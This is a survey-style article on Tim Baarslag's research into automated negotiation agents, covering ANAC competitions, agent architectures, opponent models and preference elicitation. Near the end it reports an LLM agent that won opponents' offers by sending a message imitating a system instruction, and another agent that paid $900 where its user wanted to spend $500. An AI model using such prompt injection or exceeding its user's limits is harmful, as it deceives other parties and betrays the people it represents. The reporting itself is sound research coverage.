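# Tim Baarslag on automated negotiation agents and the evaluation of cooperative AI

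## Baarslag's career, the negotiation problem and its yearly competition

Tim Baarslag is a computer scientist who leads the Intelligent and Autonomous Systems group at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI) in Amsterdam, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. He studies automated negotiation, in which a program called a negotiating agent exchanges offers on a user's behalf with a person or another program. His homepage lists smart energy trading, online trading platforms, autonomous vehicles and digital privacy assistants as practical uses.

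Baarslag studied computer science and mathematics at Utrecht University and received his doctorate from Delft University of Technology in 2014, with a thesis on decision support for automated negotiation. From 2014 to 2016 he was a research fellow at the University of Southampton, where he studied how software can obtain people's meaningful consent in digital services. He moved to CWI in 2016. Eindhoven University of Technology appointed him part-time professor of Mathematics of Cooperative AI on 1 June 2024, according to *The Math of the Deal*, CWI's notice for his September 2026 inaugural lecture. In the context of this chair, cooperative AI is the study of how machines can make good decisions jointly with people and with each other.

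Sources disagree on whether he still holds a third post, an associate professorship at Utrecht. Utrecht University listed it in April 2024, and his homepage and his profile at Eindhoven University of Technology still do. His profile on CWI's site, *Tim Baarslag*, leaves it out. In April 2026, Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, listed Utrecht as an affiliation for one of his co-authors but only CWI and Eindhoven for him. Most likely he has left Utrecht and the pages that still list the post are out of date.

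### A job contract with three issues

Suppose a job candidate and an employer have to agree on a monthly salary (€3,000, €3,500 or €4,000), a working week (32, 36 or 40 hours) and whether the job comes with a company car. Each of these points is called an issue. A complete deal consists of one option per issue, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible contracts.

Utility is a number from 0 to 1 for how good a contract is for one party. The usual way to compute it is to give each option a value between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), give each issue a weight, and add up:

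u(contract) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, where the weights sum to 1.

The two parties here want opposite things on every issue but do not care about the issues equally. Both parties value the middle salary and the middle working week at 0.5 each.

| Issue | Candidate's best option | Candidate's weight | Employer's best option | Employer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | €4,000 | 0.5 | €3,000 | 0.4 |
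| Hours | 32 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Car | yes | 0.3 | no | 0.2 |

An obvious compromise is €3,500, 36 hours and no car. It gives the candidate 0.25 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.35 and the employer 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60. With a 40-hour week and a car instead, the employer gains 0.2 on hours and loses 0.2 on the car, staying at 0.60. The candidate loses 0.1 on hours and gains 0.3 on the car, ending at 0.55. The compromise was wasteful because the candidate could have gained without the employer losing anything. Economists call a deal Pareto efficient when no such improvement is possible, and only six of the 18 contracts qualify.

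Each party also has a reservation value, the utility it gets if the talks fail. If the candidate has another job offer worth 0.4 and the employer has a second applicant worth 0.3, the obvious compromise is worse for the candidate than no deal, so the candidate should reject it. Eight of the 18 contracts give both sides at least their reservation values.

If both parties compared their tables of weights, they could quickly find those eight. Usually neither will share its table, because a candidate who admits to caring little about hours weakens their own bargaining position. Instead, they bargain under the rule of alternating offers. One side makes an offer, and the other accepts, makes a counteroffer or leaves. They take turns until one of them accepts or leaves, or time runs out. The candidate might open with €4,000, 32 hours and a car (utility 1 for the candidate, 0 for the employer), and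 the employer might reply with an offer that reverses those utilities. Each side then has to decide how fast to concede and on which issues, with only the other's offers as a guide.

### GENIUS and the tournament

It is hard to judge how good a negotiating program is, because its result depends on the opponent and on the contract under discussion. Baarslag is the leading developer of GENIUS, a software platform that addresses this by holding everything except the agents fixed. A researcher describes a set of issues and one preference profile for each side, loads two or more agents, sets a deadline and runs the negotiation. GENIUS enforces the protocol and records the offers and the result, including how far the deal fell short of the efficient ones. The issues can be numbers or categories but not continuous quantities, as *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) notes, so salaries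 in such tests come in steps.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which Baarslag helps to organise, has run on this principle every year since 2010. Entrants submit code for an agent, and every agent negotiates with every other agent on a range of problems that the organisers build by hand or model on real cases. Each agent knows its own utility function but not its opponent's. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) gives two measures that ANAC has used, an agent's average individual utility and social welfare (the sum of both sides' utilities). The 2025 main league used individual utility together with the distance to the Nash point, the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains.

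These measures can disagree, even on the small contract above.

| Contract | Candidate | Employer | Sum | Product of gains over the reservation values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3,500, 36 hours, no car | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 | none (candidate loses) |
| €3,500, 40 hours, car | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.045 |
| €4,000, 40 hours, car | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.040 |

Social welfare is highest under the third contract, and the Nash product is highest under the second. Measured by individual utility, the candidate's agent does best with the third contract and the employer's agent with the second, since no contract that the candidate could accept gives the employer more than 0.60. A round-robin average also depends on which other agents entered that year. A stubborn agent does well when most of the others concede, but the same code could do badly against equally stubborn opponents. A high rank is therefore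 evidence of how an agent performs against a particular set of opponents, and only indirect evidence of how well it would serve a user in a market.

ANAC partly makes up for this by publishing the code of every entry, so later researchers can test new agents against earlier winners. Many of the field's standard opponents are ANAC entries.

### More opponents, less information

The competition began with seven participants and two-party bargaining. By its sixteenth edition, in 2025, more than 850 people had taken part, and the organisers had removed the simplifying assumptions of the job contract roughly one at a time.

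In 2014 the competition replaced additive utility functions with non-linear ones, in which the worth of one issue could depend on what the parties agreed about another. That year's problems had between 10 and 50 issues with ten values each, so even the smallest had 10¹⁰ possible deals. Contests with more than two parties followed. In 2019 the organisers of the main league stopped giving each agent its user's full utility function and instead supplied a ranking of some of the possible deals, from which the agent had to infer the rest. The 2022 league let agents learn from their earlier sessions. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, describe the 2024 challenge, in which agents had to work out the opponent's reservation value.

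The competition added separate leagues alongside the main one. In the Supply Chain Management League, each agent runs a factory and must buy materials and sell products through several negotiations at once, so an agent gains little from buying steel at a good price if it cannot sell what it makes from it. Two other leagues began in 2017, one in which agents negotiate with humans and one based on the board game Diplomacy.

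Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding one of the European powers before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from at least one other unit. Players can use their own units for support, but each starts with only three or four, and people who play the game spend most of their time making deals. Dave de Jonge, Baarslag and colleagues reported on the 2017 and 2018 contests in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy*. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of a player, and the organisers supplied the part that chose the moves, so any gain over the same player without negotiation had to come from the deals. No agent in either year beat the player without negotiation by a significant margin.

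De Jonge and colleagues tested whether this result meant that talk matters little in Diplomacy, at least between programs, and found that forming coalitions and coordinating moves did make a difference. The agents were failing to find deals that existed. In the job contract, a program can list all 18 options and score each one, but the value of a promise in Diplomacy depends on what five other players will do next. The result also reflects the programs available at the time. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, finished in the top tenth of human players in an online league.

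The human league raised a different difficulty, because people remember how an opponent treated them. For its second edition, the organisers had each person negotiate with the same agent several times in a row and measured the agent's points and how much the person liked it. Johnathan Mell, Baarslag and colleagues published the results in 2019 as *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff*. Winning generally made people like an agent somewhat less, but an agent could win and stay well liked when the pair never discovered deals that would have been better for both. The top agent traded favours from one negotiation to the next.

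People's satisfaction ratings are weak evidence that they got a good deal, because someone who never learns that a better contract was available has no reason to resent the agent they negotiated with.

### The 2025 results and the 2026 contest in deception

The 2025 competition drew 142 researchers in 42 teams. In its main league, a "center agent" negotiated with several "edge agents" one after another, and the center agent's final utility depended on the whole set of agreements. In one scenario, a job hunter bargained with a series of employers over salary and office days and kept the best contract. In another, a buyer wanted a total of ten units of a product from several sellers and lost utility for every unit above or below ten.

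Each additional employer multiplies the number of possible outcomes. With 18 possible contracts per employer, plus the chance of no deal, five employers produce 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, combined outcomes. Aydoğan and colleagues call this "memory explosion" the biggest challenge of the league. They group the competing agents by how they account for future deals. Pessimistic agents act as if no further deal will come, contingent ones assign probabilities to later deals, and optimistic ones assume everything will go to plan.

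Two agents tied for first place among the 12 finalists, with scores of 0.399. RUFL searched a tree of future deals to a limited depth and weighted the branches by probability. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to set how fast it conceded. It ignored later deals, as did the third-placed agent, which scored 0.382. Aydoğan and colleagues argue that such pessimism limits an agent's performance, which sounds right in principle, but two of the top three agents took this approach. On these scenarios, the benefit of looking ahead seems to have been roughly offset by the computing time it took.

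All three scored far higher in the center role (0.69 to 0.73) than in the edge role (0.06 to 0.08), and the final score is the average of the two.

Simple methods also did well in the supply chain league. For the second year running, the winners of both its tracks relied on rules of thumb about the market rather than elaborate opponent models, which estimate what the other side wants or will do. From 2020 on, every finalist had been able to beat the previous year's winner. In 2025 that pattern began to break. The 2024 winner of the one-day track was still the top performer, and only one agent overtook the 2024 winner of the longer track. The game may be close to solved for agents of this type. It had also not changed since 2024, and entrants could start from the earlier winners' code.

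ANAC also ran a pilot at the 2025 conference in which attendees bargained against agents for prize money in 1,456 negotiations. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) lists the two winners as Hossein Savari and Shota Takayama. Neither was a typical member of the public, since Savari led the team behind SAC Agent and Takayama had written one of the three agents that shared first place in the one-day supply chain track.

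For 2026 the main league changed its focus to deception. The rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) give the example of Anna and Bart dividing a fruit basket. Bart likes bananas best and Anna likes them least. If Anna pretends to love bananas, she can "give them up" in return for the apples and cherries, and Bart will think she has been generous.

An agent's score under these rules has two parts. Its advantage is the share of the possible gain that it secured:

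advantage = (utility of the deal − reservation value) / (highest possible utility − reservation value)

For the contract at €3,500 with 40 hours and a car, that is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 for the candidate and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the employer. The two agents then divide one extra point. Each submits an estimate of the other's utility function, and the organisers compare the estimate's ranking of the possible deals with the true ranking, using a standard statistic (Kendall's tau) rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the two estimates score τ(A) and τ(B), agent A receives τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B)) of the point. If the candidate's agent scores 0.8 and the employer's 0.6, the point splits 0.57 to 0.43 and the totals are 0.82 and 0.86. The candidate's agent has nearly closed the gap by estimating the employer's preferences more accurately and concealing its own better.

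The extra point equals the largest advantage any deal could bring. An agent that reaches no agreement has an advantage of zero but can still get most of the point, or all of it if its opponent submits no estimate. This gives agents a strong incentive to bluff, even though the contest's organisers include a professor of cooperative AI. Aydoğan and colleagues present the theme as a way to study deception and how to counter it, and the formula rewards agents for seeing through a bluff as well as for making one.

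The human league, revived in 2026, ranked agents by the utility they achieved against people, separately assessed how their human partners perceived them, and named winners for each. Entrants could build their agent on a language model and have it send persuasive text with its offers. ANAC (2026) counted 190 people and 78 qualified entries across that year's leagues and announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August. In 2027, ANAC will add a league in which an agent and a person team up against a third party and are scored on their joint result.

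## How an agent chooses offers, models its opponent and decides when to accept

### One turn of a BOA agent

A tournament ranks negotiating agents without explaining their results. An agent might predict its opponent's preferences very well and still score badly because it concedes too fast. In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues split an agent into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance condition so that such causes can be told apart. They named the design the BOA architecture, after the initials of its three parts.

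Suppose the employer in the job negotiation has just offered €3,500, 40 hours and a car, which is worth 0.55 to the candidate. The candidate's agent adds the offer to its record and updates its opponent model. Its bidding strategy then sets a target, say a utility between 0.7 and 0.8, and lists the contracts in that range:

| Contract | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000, 40 hours, car | 0.80 | 0.40 |
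| €3,500, 32 hours, car | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| €4,000, 32 hours, no car | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The agent knows only the candidate's column, so it uses its opponent model to estimate the employer's. If the employer has asked for 40 hours in every offer but has changed its position on the car, a model that counts repetitions will give hours a high weight and rate the contract with 40 hours higher.

The agent applies its acceptance condition last. It compares the employer's offer (0.55) with the one it is about to make (0.80), and since the employer's is worse, it sends its own. Many acceptance rules depend on what the agent would otherwise propose, so it doesn't check the incoming offer first, even though that would save computing time.

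Large negotiations have too many possible deals to list. In 2023 Thimjo Koça, Dave de Jonge and Baarslag published search algorithms that run on ordinary hardware and find suitable offers among as many as 10²⁵⁰ possible deals.

### Swapping the parts

Standard connections between the parts let researchers combine one agent's bidding strategy with another's acceptance condition. Baarslag and colleagues rebuilt agents from the 2010 to 2012 editions of ANAC from these parts and checked that they still performed like the originals (average utility changed by at most 0.015). They then tried each agent's bidding strategy with three opponent models and 15 acceptance conditions, against the eight agents of the 2012 contest. This was feasible because two agents that differ only in their acceptance condition make identical offers until one of them accepts, so a single negotiation can test all 15 conditions.

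New combinations improved 16 of the 19 agents. IAMcrazyHaggler rose from twelfth place to fourth and gained 0.19 in utility, and HardHeaded, the 2011 winner, rose from ninth to third. CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, gained only 0.001 on the full set of problems. The researchers used the same negotiations to pick the best of up to 45 combinations and to measure the gain, so some of the smaller improvements may be luck.

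A better acceptance condition often helped more than a better opponent model, and the three opponent models tested gave similar results. But all three were good models, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent can do without one.

The main limit of the method is that the parts interact. In some agents, the bidding strategy and the acceptance condition share a target utility or a set of variables. The researchers could detach only the bidding strategy from CUHKAgent, and they left ValueModelAgent in one piece. Even when the code separates cleanly, an acceptance threshold that suits a slow conceder may be wrong for a fast one. Combining the best bidding strategy, the best opponent model and the best acceptance condition therefore need not produce the best agent, and Baarslag and colleagues left open whether it does.

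A later version, *RLBOA* (Bakker, Hammond and colleagues, 2019), replaced the hand-written bidding strategy with one learned through Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. A table with an entry for every contract would be far too large, so *RLBOA* describes contracts by their utility alone. For example, the agent learns when to ask for a deal with a utility of about 0.8, whatever that deal contains. This also lets it apply what it has learned to new opponents and negotiation problems.

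### What an agent can learn about its opponent

Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) surveyed almost two decades of research on opponent models in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*. They found that every model was built to learn some combination of four things about the opponent.

| What the agent estimates | Common methods |
|---|---|
| Preferences | Bayesian learning, counting repeated options, matching the opponent to a known type, mining data on past customers |
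| Bidding strategy | Regression, time-series forecasting, neural networks |
| Acceptance strategy, including the reservation value | Bayesian learning, regression, interpolation from offers that opponents accepted before |
| Deadline | Bayesian learning, regression |

Bayesian learning starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that fit the evidence. Suppose a buyer thinks a seller's lowest acceptable price is either €80 or €100, with equal probability. The seller soon comes down to €120, and the buyer judges this move three times as likely from a seller who would take €80 as from one who would take no less than €100. The probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the buyer's estimate of the lowest price falls from €90 to €85. With several issues the method becomes slow, because the number of possible preference profiles grows exponentially with the number of issues,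 whereas counting how often the opponent repeats an option is cruder but much faster.

Regression works when the agent can guess the form of the opponent's strategy. Many agents concede according to a formula that depends only on time:

u(t) = P_min + (P_max − P_min)(1 − t^(1/e))

Here t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, u(t) is the utility the agent asks for, and e sets how early the agent concedes. If the target falls from 1 to 0.4 over the negotiation, an agent with e = 0.2 still asks for 0.98 at the halfway point, while one with e = 2 asks for 0.58. An opponent can fit this curve to the offers so far to estimate e and the final target, which is often close to the reservation value.

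These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Every method in the survey for learning a reservation value or deadline assumed a single issue, such as price, and most also assumed that the opponent followed a particular kind of strategy. Methods for learning preferences often assume that people give way first on the issues they care about least. The 2026 ANAC rules encourage agents to bluff, which breaks that assumption.

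Researchers evaluate an opponent model either by comparing its estimate with the opponent's true preferences, as the ANAC organisers did in 2026, or by measuring how much utility an agent gains from using it. An accurate model may bring little gain if the bidding strategy makes poor use of it. The survey found that studies used such different measures and test problems that their results mostly could not be compared.

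### Planning a sequence of offers

Suppose the agent has estimated, for each possible offer, the probability p that the opponent would accept it. It can then plan its offers in advance. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, give the expected utility of a plan with k offers and a reservation value r:

EU = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ(1 − p₁)…(1 − pᵢ₋₁) + r(1 − p₁)…(1 − pₖ)

Each term in the sum except the last is the utility of an offer times the chance that the opponent accepts it after refusing all the earlier ones. The last term covers the case where the opponent refuses every offer.

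The agent should make the offers in its plan in order of decreasing utility, whatever those offers are. If x is worth more than y, making x just before y rather than just after adds pₓp_y(uₓ − u_y) to the expected utility of that pair. The gain comes from the case where the opponent would have accepted either offer, because the agent then gets x instead of y.

Choosing which offers to include is harder, because 18 possible contracts and ten offers allow about 3.6 trillion sequences. Florijn and colleagues prove that a greedy method finds the best one. The method starts with an empty plan and repeatedly adds whichever offer raises the expected utility most, putting the plan in order after each addition. The number of steps grows with n²D, where n is the number of possible contracts and D is the number of offers allowed. Here n²D is about 3,000.

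Economists know this as the College Problem, in which a student can apply to only a few colleges and wants the best mix of long shots and safe choices. The student applies to all the chosen colleges at once and attends the best one that admits them, while the negotiator makes one offer at a time, from best to worst, and stops at the first acceptance. Both get the best option on their list that the other side will accept, so the expected value is the same.

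Suppose an agent can make two offers and has three to choose from: A (utility 0.9, acceptance probability 0.2), C (0.8 and 0.4) and B (0.6 and 0.7).

| Plan | EU with no backup | EU with a backup worth 0.5 | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 0.436 | **0.676** | 48% |
| A then B | 0.516 | 0.636 | 24% |
| C then B | **0.572** | 0.662 | 18% |

With no backup, the greedy method first picks B, which has the highest expected value on its own (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42), and then adds C. With a reservation value of 0.5, it picks C and then A. It leaves out B because B is now only 0.1 better than no deal, so its high chance of acceptance adds little expected value. A good backup makes the agent concede less and run a much higher risk of ending without a deal.

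The proof assumes that the acceptance probabilities stay fixed during the negotiation. In practice, a refusal is evidence about what else the opponent will refuse. Suppose the opponent likes B best and A least, and accepts anything above a fixed but unknown threshold. After refusing C, the opponent accepts B with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.7. With the backup of 0.5, offering C then B is now worth 0.65 and offering A then C is worth 0.64, so the more cautious plan is best again. The backup would have to be worth more than about 0.53, instead of 0.45, before holding out became the better plan. A better backup still favours holding out, but an agent that treats refusals as independent will hold out too readily.

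### When to accept

The plan above also does not account for the opponent's offers. The simplest acceptance condition is a fixed threshold, such as accepting any offer worth at least 0.7. Another common rule is to accept any offer at least as good as the one the agent is about to make. This works well if the agent's own demands are sensible, but a stubborn agent may still be asking for 0.95 just before the deadline and turn down the best offer it will get. Some agents therefore switch to a more lenient rule in the last few percent of the time.

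Optimal stopping replaces these rules of thumb with a calculation. The agent should accept an offer if its utility is higher than the expected utility of waiting. Suppose that each future offer is equally likely to have any utility from 0 to 1, that the agent cannot return to an offer it has refused, and that failing to agree has a utility of 0. With one more offer to come, the expected utility of waiting is 0.5, the average utility of an offer.

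With n offers left, the agent will accept the next one if it exceeds vₙ₋₁, the value of waiting again. This happens with probability 1 − vₙ₋₁ and brings (1 + vₙ₋₁)/2 on average. Otherwise the agent is left with vₙ₋₁. Adding the two cases gives

vₙ = (1 + vₙ₋₁²)/2

The values for one, two and three offers left are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.695. An agent that receives an offer of 0.65 should therefore refuse it if three more are coming and accept it if only two are. A reservation value replaces the zero at the start of the calculation. In this example, a reservation value of 0.5 raises the threshold by the same amount as one extra offer would.

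Opponents usually concede over time and respond to what the agent does, so their offers are not random draws. The stopping rule in Baarslag and colleagues' experiments therefore predicted future offers from the opponent's past ones. It was the best acceptance condition for 12 of the 16 agents they improved, but CUHKAgent, the strongest of the 16, did best with the simple rule of comparing the incoming offer with its own next one.

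### Several deals at once

All of this assumes one opponent and one deal. In *Multi-deal Negotiation*, Baarslag (2024) gives the example of a magazine publisher that needs two litres of yellow ink and one of red, and bargains with suppliers in China, Italy and India at the same time. If the Italian supplier turns out to have no red ink, the publisher has to get it elsewhere.

As in the 2025 ANAC league, the value of each deal depends on the others. Suppose the publisher buys one litre of yellow ink for $300 with delivery in five days, and another for $500 with delivery tomorrow. Baarslag combines such offers by adding the quantities, averaging the prices and taking the later delivery date, so the combined deal is two litres at $400 each, delivered in five days. If the publisher needs both litres before it can print, it has paid extra for faster delivery it cannot use, which an agent that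 handled each purchase separately could not detect.

Baarslag divides the problem of concurrent negotiation into three parts. The protocol must let the parties replace or withdraw offers, which the alternating-offers rule does not allow. Each negotiator must forecast its result before the talks end. A coordinator must then decide what to buy from whom, and there is an enormous number of ways to divide the order. If only price and quantity matter, it can buy from the cheapest sellers first, but no such shortcut exists yet for deals with many interacting issues.

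Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession*, study the simpler case of buying one item from any of several sellers. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions on sellers' prices, a buyer who runs more negotiations in parallel should offer less in each, because the others act as a backup. To have an 80% chance of a deal, a buyer with one seller needs to offer a price that the seller would accept 80% of the time. With three independent sellers, a price that each would accept about 42% of the time is enough. Parallel negotiations also create the risk that two sellers accept at once, so Xu and Zhu include the cost of cancelling the extra deal.

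### Agents that talk

The methods described so far use only the offers. Baarslag and colleagues pointed out in their survey that programs may exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while people may exchange as few as ten and make up for it by talking about what they want. Agents built on language models are closer to people in this respect.

In 2025 researchers at MIT ran a large competition between such agents, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). The 278 participants wrote instructions for agents, which then bargained with each other over a chair, a rental contract and a job. After 180,098 negotiations, the researchers used a language model to score each agent's instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Agents with warmer instructions earned more points overall.

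Warmer agents reached more deals. But when the researchers counted only the negotiations that ended in agreement, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and dominant agents earned more. In the expected utility formula, warmth seems to raise the probability of acceptance, p, and slightly lower the utility of the deal, u. A model in which p depends only on the contract misses this effect, because the same contract can have a better chance of acceptance in a friendlier message. The formula still works if the agent estimates p for the offer and its wording together.

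The evidence for a causal effect of warmth is weaker than the number of negotiations suggests. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. The two most telling examples also differ in more than tone. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), opponents often walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use "ruthless tactics". "Therapist 2.0", which did well, was both warm and dominant. It was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value".

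Because warmth helps by avoiding failed talks, its advantage should shrink when failure does little harm or when the other side has very poor alternatives to a deal. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes Jared Curhan, a co-author of the study, making the second point. The first fits the results of a different experiment, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), which compared 216 people, several language models and specially built Bayesian agents in a trading game. The Bayesian agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that others frequently rejected.

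Agents that talk can also learn their opponents' preferences without an opponent model, by getting opponents to reveal them. One successful agent in the MIT competition, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their opening, middle and final offers and promising that it would not see the answers. Language models can also exceed their own user's limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

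One remedy is to limit the language model's control over prices. In Xu and Zhu's design, a separate program checks every price the model proposes against a cap. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes an agent that buys transport from trucking companies and sets all its prices with a version of the time-based concession formula above. A language model only puts the prices into words, so a manipulative message cannot change them through the model. Under the formula, the agent concedes early when the gap between the lowest price and the target is small and holds out when the gap is large. If the target changes during the talks, the agent continues from its last offer and never takes back a concession.

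Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with a language model that set its own prices, in simulated negotiations with scripted truckers.

| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Share of the price range saved, when there was a deal | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Withdrawn concessions per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The difference in deals was not statistically significant, but the difference in savings was. But the savings figure leaves out failed negotiations, and the language model closed far more deals with the most stubborn truckers (33% against 4%). If failed negotiations count as zero savings, the two are nearly equal, at about 0.44 and 0.45. The formula's real advantages are that it is cheap to run, predictable and easy to audit.

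The language model in this test was also small, with 20 billion parameters, and had no instruction against withdrawing concessions. Stronger models negotiate much better. *PieArena* (2026) tested frontier models on business-school cases, compared them with 167 sessions between people at an elite business school, and found that the best agents negotiated as well as MBA students.

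## How an agent can represent its user, and Baarslag's views on delegation

An agent that bargains as well as an MBA student can still get a bad deal if it is wrong about what its user wants. In the job negotiation, the candidate's weights were taken as given, but few people could say offhand whether they would give a company car a weight of 0.3 or 0.2.

### Three kinds of autonomy

In the 2017 paper *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues argued that people still rarely let programs negotiate for them because an agent needs three kinds of autonomy, which researchers had mostly developed separately.

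| Kind of autonomy | Meaning | Systems that had it | What those systems lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Working without help | Trading bots, eBay programs that bid in the last second | Freedom to depart from simple fixed rules |
| Self-directedness | Choosing how to pursue a goal | ANAC agents | A way to find out what a user wants |
| Interdependence | Working with the user, with influence in both directions | Systems that advise or train human negotiators | The power to decide, which stayed with the person |

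They named several obstacles to combining all three. An agent needs an accurate picture of its user's preferences and of the subject under negotiation. It also needs a long-term perspective, because it may face the same parties many times while its user's preferences change. Finally, users have to trust it. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues developed the argument at greater length in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (2017). In 2022 Baarslag and the same four co-authors published another version as a book chapter, and still considered truly autonomous negotiators rare in practice.

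Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran for a week among 69 of its employees. Its language model, Claude, interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then bargained on their behalf. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no fixed protocol and no formal model of the more than 500 items on offer. Baarslag and colleagues had expected experts in formal modelling to be "pivotal" to the business of negotiation agents, but that no longer looks right for everyday purchases now that language models can bargain this way.

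The agents in this market lacked interdependence. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and the agents could not consult their users afterwards. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had modeled his taste well but had no information that he had no use for a second one.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking users more questions would prevent some of these mistakes, but people tire of answering them. Baarslag writes in *Computers that Negotiate on our behalf*, a 2018 magazine article, that users are often "unwilling or unable" to specify their preferences fully. An agent therefore has to work out which questions are worth bothering the user with.

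Baarslag and Gerding (2015) based their method in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation During Negotiation* on a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. In this problem, Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value. She pays to open a box, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps the best prize she has found. In a negotiation, each box is a possible deal, and opening it means asking the user how good that deal would be.

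Pandora's rule gives each deal an index z, which solves

E[max(u − z, 0)] = cost

Here u is the deal's unknown utility and E is the expected value. The left side is the average gain from learning u when the agent already has a deal worth z, so z is the point at which the question is just worth asking. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index first. It stops when the best deal it has found is worth at least the highest remaining index.

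Suppose each question reduces the final payoff by 0.05. Deal X is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and deal Y is equally likely to be worth 0.6 or 0.5.

- For X, 0.5 × (0.9 − z) = 0.05, so z = 0.8.
- For Y, 0.5 × (0.6 − z) = 0.05, so z = 0.5.

The agent should ask about X first, although X has the lower average (0.50 against 0.55). If X is worth 0.9, the agent can stop, because Y cannot be worth more. If X is worth 0.1, the agent asks about Y. After a deduction for each question, this plan is worth 0.65 on average. Starting with Y is worth only 0.625, because X is still worth asking about after either answer, so the agent always asks both questions.

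Pandora has to open a box before taking its contents, but an agent can propose a deal without first asking the user about it. Once the agent knows that X is worth 0.1, it could propose Y, which is better in either case. Skipping the second question raises the average to 0.675.

Asking the user about a deal is also less useful when the opponent will probably refuse it. Suppose the opponent would accept Y for certain but X only half the time, and a refusal leaves the user with nothing. Proposing X is then worth 0.45 or 0.05, so its index drops to 0.35 and the agent should ask the user about Y first.

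Baarslag and Gerding have the agent decide at every stage of the negotiation how much more to ask its user. They combined this policy with well-known negotiation strategies and found that it significantly outperformed other ways of choosing questions.

Few people can say that a contract is worth exactly 0.9 to them, so an agent may do better with simpler questions. Baarslag and colleagues give the example of asking whether a deal is worth more than 0.5. Suppose the deal's utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent has an alternative worth 0.5. The agent takes the deal if the user says yes, since it is then worth 0.75 on average, and otherwise keeps the alternative. The average result is 0.625, so asking adds 0.125. If the alternative were worth 0.8, asking would add nothing, because the agent would keep the alternative whatever the user said.

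Baarslag describes a model he developed with Michael Kaisers that finds the point at which further questions are no longer worthwhile. They planned to try it in 2018 with a community of households in Amsterdam, as part of an energy management project. ANAC took up the same problem in its 2020 main league. According to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, agents could pay to ask the user for more information while they negotiated. In the CWI interview *Have a computer negotiate for you*, Baarslag said his group's method could learn what mattered to a user, sometimes with fewer than twenty questions.

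Some negotiations leave an agent no time to question its user. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* gives the example of neighbours' devices trading energy too quickly for people to take part, so the agent has to learn their preferences beforehand. Answering questions also means giving up some privacy. Baarslag and colleagues point out that job candidates do not need to tell their agent that they want maternity leave if leave is not part of the contract.

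People's answers also depend on how the agent asks, which is a harder problem for all these methods. Baarslag and colleagues note that people can reverse their preferences when the same outcome looks like a loss instead of a gain, and that they care about both the terms of a deal and how the other side reached it with them. Pandora's rule treats u as a fixed number that the agent can reveal by asking. If the wording of the question changes that number, making the question less of a burden or timing it better does not solve the problem.

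### Bargaining over app permissions

Baarslag and his colleagues tested these ideas on phone permissions, where people have little patience for questions. Many apps require access to personal data they do not need, and users must accept or do without the app. *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty* (2022), by Dorota Filipczuk, Baarslag and two colleagues, compared these take-it-or-leave-it requests with negotiation, in which the two sides could exchange offers on some or all of the permissions. Participants used an experimental tool on their own phones. One version of the method learned each user's preferences individually, and another relied on the user's general privacy type.

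When users could negotiate, they shared personal data 2.5 times as often as with an all-or-nothing choice, and they regretted their decisions no more. Negotiating could also take less mental effort.

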